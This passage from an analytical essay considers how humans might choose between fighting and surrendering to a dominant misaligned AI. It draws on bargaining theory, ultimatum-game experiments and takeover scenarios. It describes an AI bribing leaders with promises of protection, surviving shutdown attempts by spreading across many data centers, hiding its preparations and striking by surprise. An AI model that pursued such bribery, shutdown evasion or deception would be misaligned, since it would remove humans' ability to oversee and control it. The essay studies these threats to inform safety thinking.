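The AI could make sure it wasn't. Protecting one politician and his family would take very little of its resources, and it could provide some benefits in advance, such as money or medical treatment. In his 2022 essay "AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined", the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky lists sincere promises of good treatment among the ways AI systems might recruit human allies.

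A leader still couldn't enforce a promise of protection after he had given up his weapons. If the AI dealt with ten leaders in turn, it would have a reason to treat the first nine well, so that the next would accept, but no such reason to keep its promise to the tenth.

Good personal terms can also persuade a leader to surrender when his people would do better to fight. The table shows four cases, assuming each leader cares only about his own survival.

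| Who is choosing | Chance of surviving a surrender | Chance of surviving a war | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public in a hopeless war | 50% | 2% | Surrender |
| Their leader, if the AI would execute him | 0% | 2% | Fight |
| The public in a war they might win | 20% | 30% | Fight |
| Their leader, if the AI promises to protect him | 40% | 30% | Surrender |

The same selfishness causes a hopeless war in one country and a harmful surrender in the other. The surrender happens in the war that humans have a 30 percent chance of winning. An AI has the most to gain from buying off leaders in a war like that, because it could easily lose.

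Requiring several people to approve a surrender would make it harder for the AI to buy one. In 1945, any of Japan's six leaders could block a decision, so an AI facing a similar council would have to satisfy every member. But such a rule would let one frightened or stubborn member keep a country in a hopeless war. The AI might also be able to weaken the country's defenses without the council's approval, by winning over just one general or the engineer who runs a military network.

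Maduro's reported request for an amnesty shows that rulers do bargain over their personal safety. Whether they would do so with an AI, and believe its offer, is conjecture.

### Switches, data centers and friendly machines

The most obvious hope is that people could turn the AI off, since they build and run the power stations and data centers it depends on. If they could, the AI would not be dominant. Officials who rely on an off-switch therefore do not think the war is hopeless, and they may be right. In 2022, for example, Ukrainians had better reasons to expect to hold Kyiv than most foreign analysts thought.

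But a shutdown may look easier than it is. Suppose an AI can keep going as long as one of the twenty data centers it occupies is still running, and officials have a 90 percent chance of shutting down each one. If the attempts are independent, the chance of stopping them all is only

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12.

With fifty data centers, the chance of stopping them all is about 0.5 percent. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman argued in 1974 that people tend to overestimate the chance that every step in a series will succeed, which makes them too optimistic about plans. Their evidence concerns people in general rather than ministers dealing with an AI. Cutting power to a whole region might improve the odds by stopping many sites at once, but it would also shut down hospitals and water pumps, so officials might hesitate until the AI had its own generators.

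They might also hope that another AI would rescue them, much as the Melians looked to Sparta and Japan looked to Moscow. The rescuer would have to be strong enough to affect the outcome and willing to take the risk, and humans would depend on it if it won. Officials would probably hear about its intentions from the system itself, which might promise help whether or not it meant to give any. The rescuer might even be a copy of the enemy, since Goldstein counts a swarm of identical agents among humanity's possible opponents. Still, a third party can make a difference without fighting, as when Stalin's fear of British and French intervention helped Finland get a limited peace.

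In past wars, leaders usually learned from the fighting that they were losing, but this might not happen in a war with an AI. Goldstein thinks such a war could be largely about access to information and control of parts of the internet, where AI systems might make decisions in nanoseconds. Officials might not know how the war was going, or might lose it before they could revise their estimates. In that case, mistaken hope could cause the war and would be corrected too late to end it.

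### Whether yielding to a machine is humiliating

People might find it easier to yield to a machine than to a rival nation, because it isn't an old enemy and can't gloat over them afterward. Or they might find it harder, because humans made the machine and are used to giving it orders. No experiment has tested this with surrender. The nearest evidence comes from ultimatum games in which a machine proposes the split.

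Sanfey and colleagues (2003), in *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game*, scanned the brains of nineteen people while they responded to proposals for splitting $10. Each person met ten supposed partners beforehand, then got ten offers from them and ten identical ones from a computer, though the researchers had scripted all the offers. People refused about half of the human partners' $2 offers and about 60 percent of their $1 offers, but refused the same offers from a computer significantly less often. Unfair human offers also produced more activity in the anterior insula, a brain region associated with anger and disgust. This suggests that people objected to their treatment by another person as well as to the small sum, but the sample was small and the anterior insula is active in many other states, including hunger.

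Other researchers have found gaps of very different sizes. *Money talks* (2014) varied the amount of money at stake. In *There's Something about a Fair Split* (2012), a computer sometimes made the proposer's choice, and *Agency matters! Social preferences in the three-person ultimatum game* (2013) added a third player who had no say. In *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026), Vijayakumar, Yang and DeFranza had people play once for real money against what they believed was either an AI or another person. TechRound gives the acceptance rates for an offer of 10 cents.

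| Experiment | Offers counted | Refused from a human | Refused from a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| *There's Something about a Fair Split* | Unfair | 33% | 31% |
| *Agency matters!* | All | 48% | 47% |
| *Money talks* | All | 34% | 18% |
| Vijayakumar and colleagues | 10 cents | 63% | 51% |

Vijayakumar and colleagues attribute their result to people's belief that AI decides by reason and humans by feeling. People in a separate study rated a typical AI 8.4 and a typical person 4.3 on a scale from 1 (feeling) to 9 (reason). In Whitehead's *People act more rationally when they think they are dealing with AI*, Vijayakumar speculates that people refuse unfair human offers because they expect reciprocity and emotional fairness from each other. A low offer from a machine may seem less insulting.

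Experiments with language models have not always found this. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) let ChatGPT make decisions for real participants. People demanded more from ChatGPT than from a human, with an average minimum of 4.17 compared with 4.12. The difference was statistically significant but only about 1 percent.

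In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had people bargain with a GPT-based agent over several rounds of offers and counteroffers. They found no significant difference in how willing people were to accept unfair offers from a human and from an AI bargaining for itself. They also cite a 2025 experiment by Borthakur and colleagues, in which people who played repeatedly refused unfair offers more often from an AI than from a human. In Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues' *Ultimatum Bargaining*, people generally treated human and algorithmic opponents alike.

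Taken together, these experiments do not show that people reliably resent unfair offers less when a machine makes them. In some of them, a person profits from the machine's offer, which may affect how people respond. Fu and colleagues found that responders accepted unfair AI offers more readily when the AI's earnings might go to another participant. People would not have that reason to accept unfair terms from a misaligned AI seizing power for itself.

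People may even feel more entitled to refuse a machine. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, ran two experiments with a total of 2,658 people in Britain and the United States. Participants thought it more appropriate to refuse an offer from a machine than from a human, although the machine was acting on a person's behalf.

### From ten cents to surrender

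People may accept a computer's bad offer because refusing can't punish a computer, which has no use for money. *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* (2023) tested what happens when refusal can't hurt a human proposer either. People refused 33.3 percent of unfair offers in the ordinary game, where refusal takes money away from the proposer, but only 6.5 percent when the proposer kept the money regardless. Defying a dominant AI is closer to the second game, because refusal would probably do it little harm.

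In 2009 the psychologist Toshio Yamagishi and his colleagues found that roughly a third or more of their participants rejected unfair offers even when doing so only made them poorer. The review *Characterizing Ultimatum Game responders* (2026) reports that people who see their position as weak may accept unfair offers, but that feeling powerless can also lead them to retaliate.

The stakes are another difference. In *Money talks*, people refused 56 percent of unfair offers when little money was at stake and 38 percent when more was. This fits the result in Meghalaya, where the sums were much larger and refusals almost disappeared. But games against machines are as far from war as games between people, so they can at most suggest that people may resent an offer less when it comes from a machine. They don't show whether people would let a machine govern them.

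Vijayakumar and colleagues cite a 2021 finding that a majority of Europeans supported replacing national parliamentarians with algorithms, which suggests that not everyone finds being governed by a machine shameful. But the respondents were presumably imagining a tool that they could choose and later remove, which they could not do with a conqueror.

People may also see a dominant AI as much more like a person than the computers in these games. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses*, reviewed 162 studies and found that people attribute less agency and responsibility to artificial partners than to human ones. That could make a machine's demands less insulting. But their February 2024 search missed most research on recent systems, and an AI that had just defeated several armies would be hard to see as lacking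 agency.

Suppose submission to a machine is a fifth less humiliating than submission to people. In the earlier hopeless war (p = 0.05, c = 0.20), the weaker side should refuse a demand for everything if s, the loss it suffers by submitting, is above 0.15. A people with an s of 0.18 against a human enemy would fight that enemy but yield to a machine, because s would fall to about 0.14. A people with an s of 0.50 would fight either. We can't measure s from the games, and a fifth is a guess, but a modest difference would change the decision only for a people already close to the threshold.

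The experiments may be more relevant to the period before an AI becomes dominant, when humans could still make the offers. Participants in Dvorak and colleagues' experiment offered ChatGPT less than a human, an average of 4.53 instead of 4.81. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) studied 2,234 people bargaining in groups of three, where any two could agree on a split. All the players were human, but the researchers labeled some as AI. In mixed groups, those players earned about 18 percent less, and the gap was nearly twice as large when most of the group had human labels.

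If governments were equally stingy, they might offer an AI too little while they still had leverage and lose the chance of a good deal. This is only an analogy, since a person labeled as AI in an online game cannot threaten the other players.

### Whether there would be a moment to choose

These motives matter only if someone gets to choose. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that a misaligned AI might cooperate while it was weak, prepare in secret and strike without warning once it was strong enough. In "AGI Ruin", a 2022 essay, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky described an AI that secretly has tiny machines built, spreads them through the air and kills everyone at about the same time. Nobody in that scenario would have a chance to fight or capitulate.

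It assumes an AI could prepare such an attack unnoticed. An AI that still needed factories, workers or large amounts of electricity would be easier to detect, and might have to fight or bargain in the open.

An AI that could do either would have to weigh the advantage of surprise against the chance of an easy surrender. Suppose it has a 99 percent chance of winning by surprise. If it makes an offer first and every state accepts, it wins for certain, but if any state refuses, the warning lowers its chance to 95 percent. Let a be the chance that every state accepts. The AI should make the offer only if

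a + 0.95(1 − a) > 0.99,

which means that a must be above 80 percent. Ten states that each have a 95 percent chance of accepting, and decide independently, would all accept only 60 percent of the time. The AI should therefore attack without asking. If the ten react together to the same events, as in the earlier example, they all accept about 90 percent of the time, and the AI should make the offer. The numbers are again invented, but they show how humanity's divisions could deprive it of a choice that every one of its governments would probably have made peacefully.

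Humans might also lose control without any attack. In his 2019 essay "What failure looks like", the AI researcher Paul Christiano described people gradually handing over decisions to systems that pursue easily measured goals, until human judgment no longer has much influence. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues suggested in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and may stop doing so once AI can fill those roles.

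If officials handed control to AI one decision at a time, nobody would have demanded it, so this would not be capitulation in the sense used here. A minister would decide whether to automate one more tax office, and a general would decide whether to let software choose targets as quickly as the enemy's does. Neither would feel humiliated or see any reason to fight. The Baltic states' decision to let in Soviet garrisons was similar, although those governments knew they were dealing with a foreign power.
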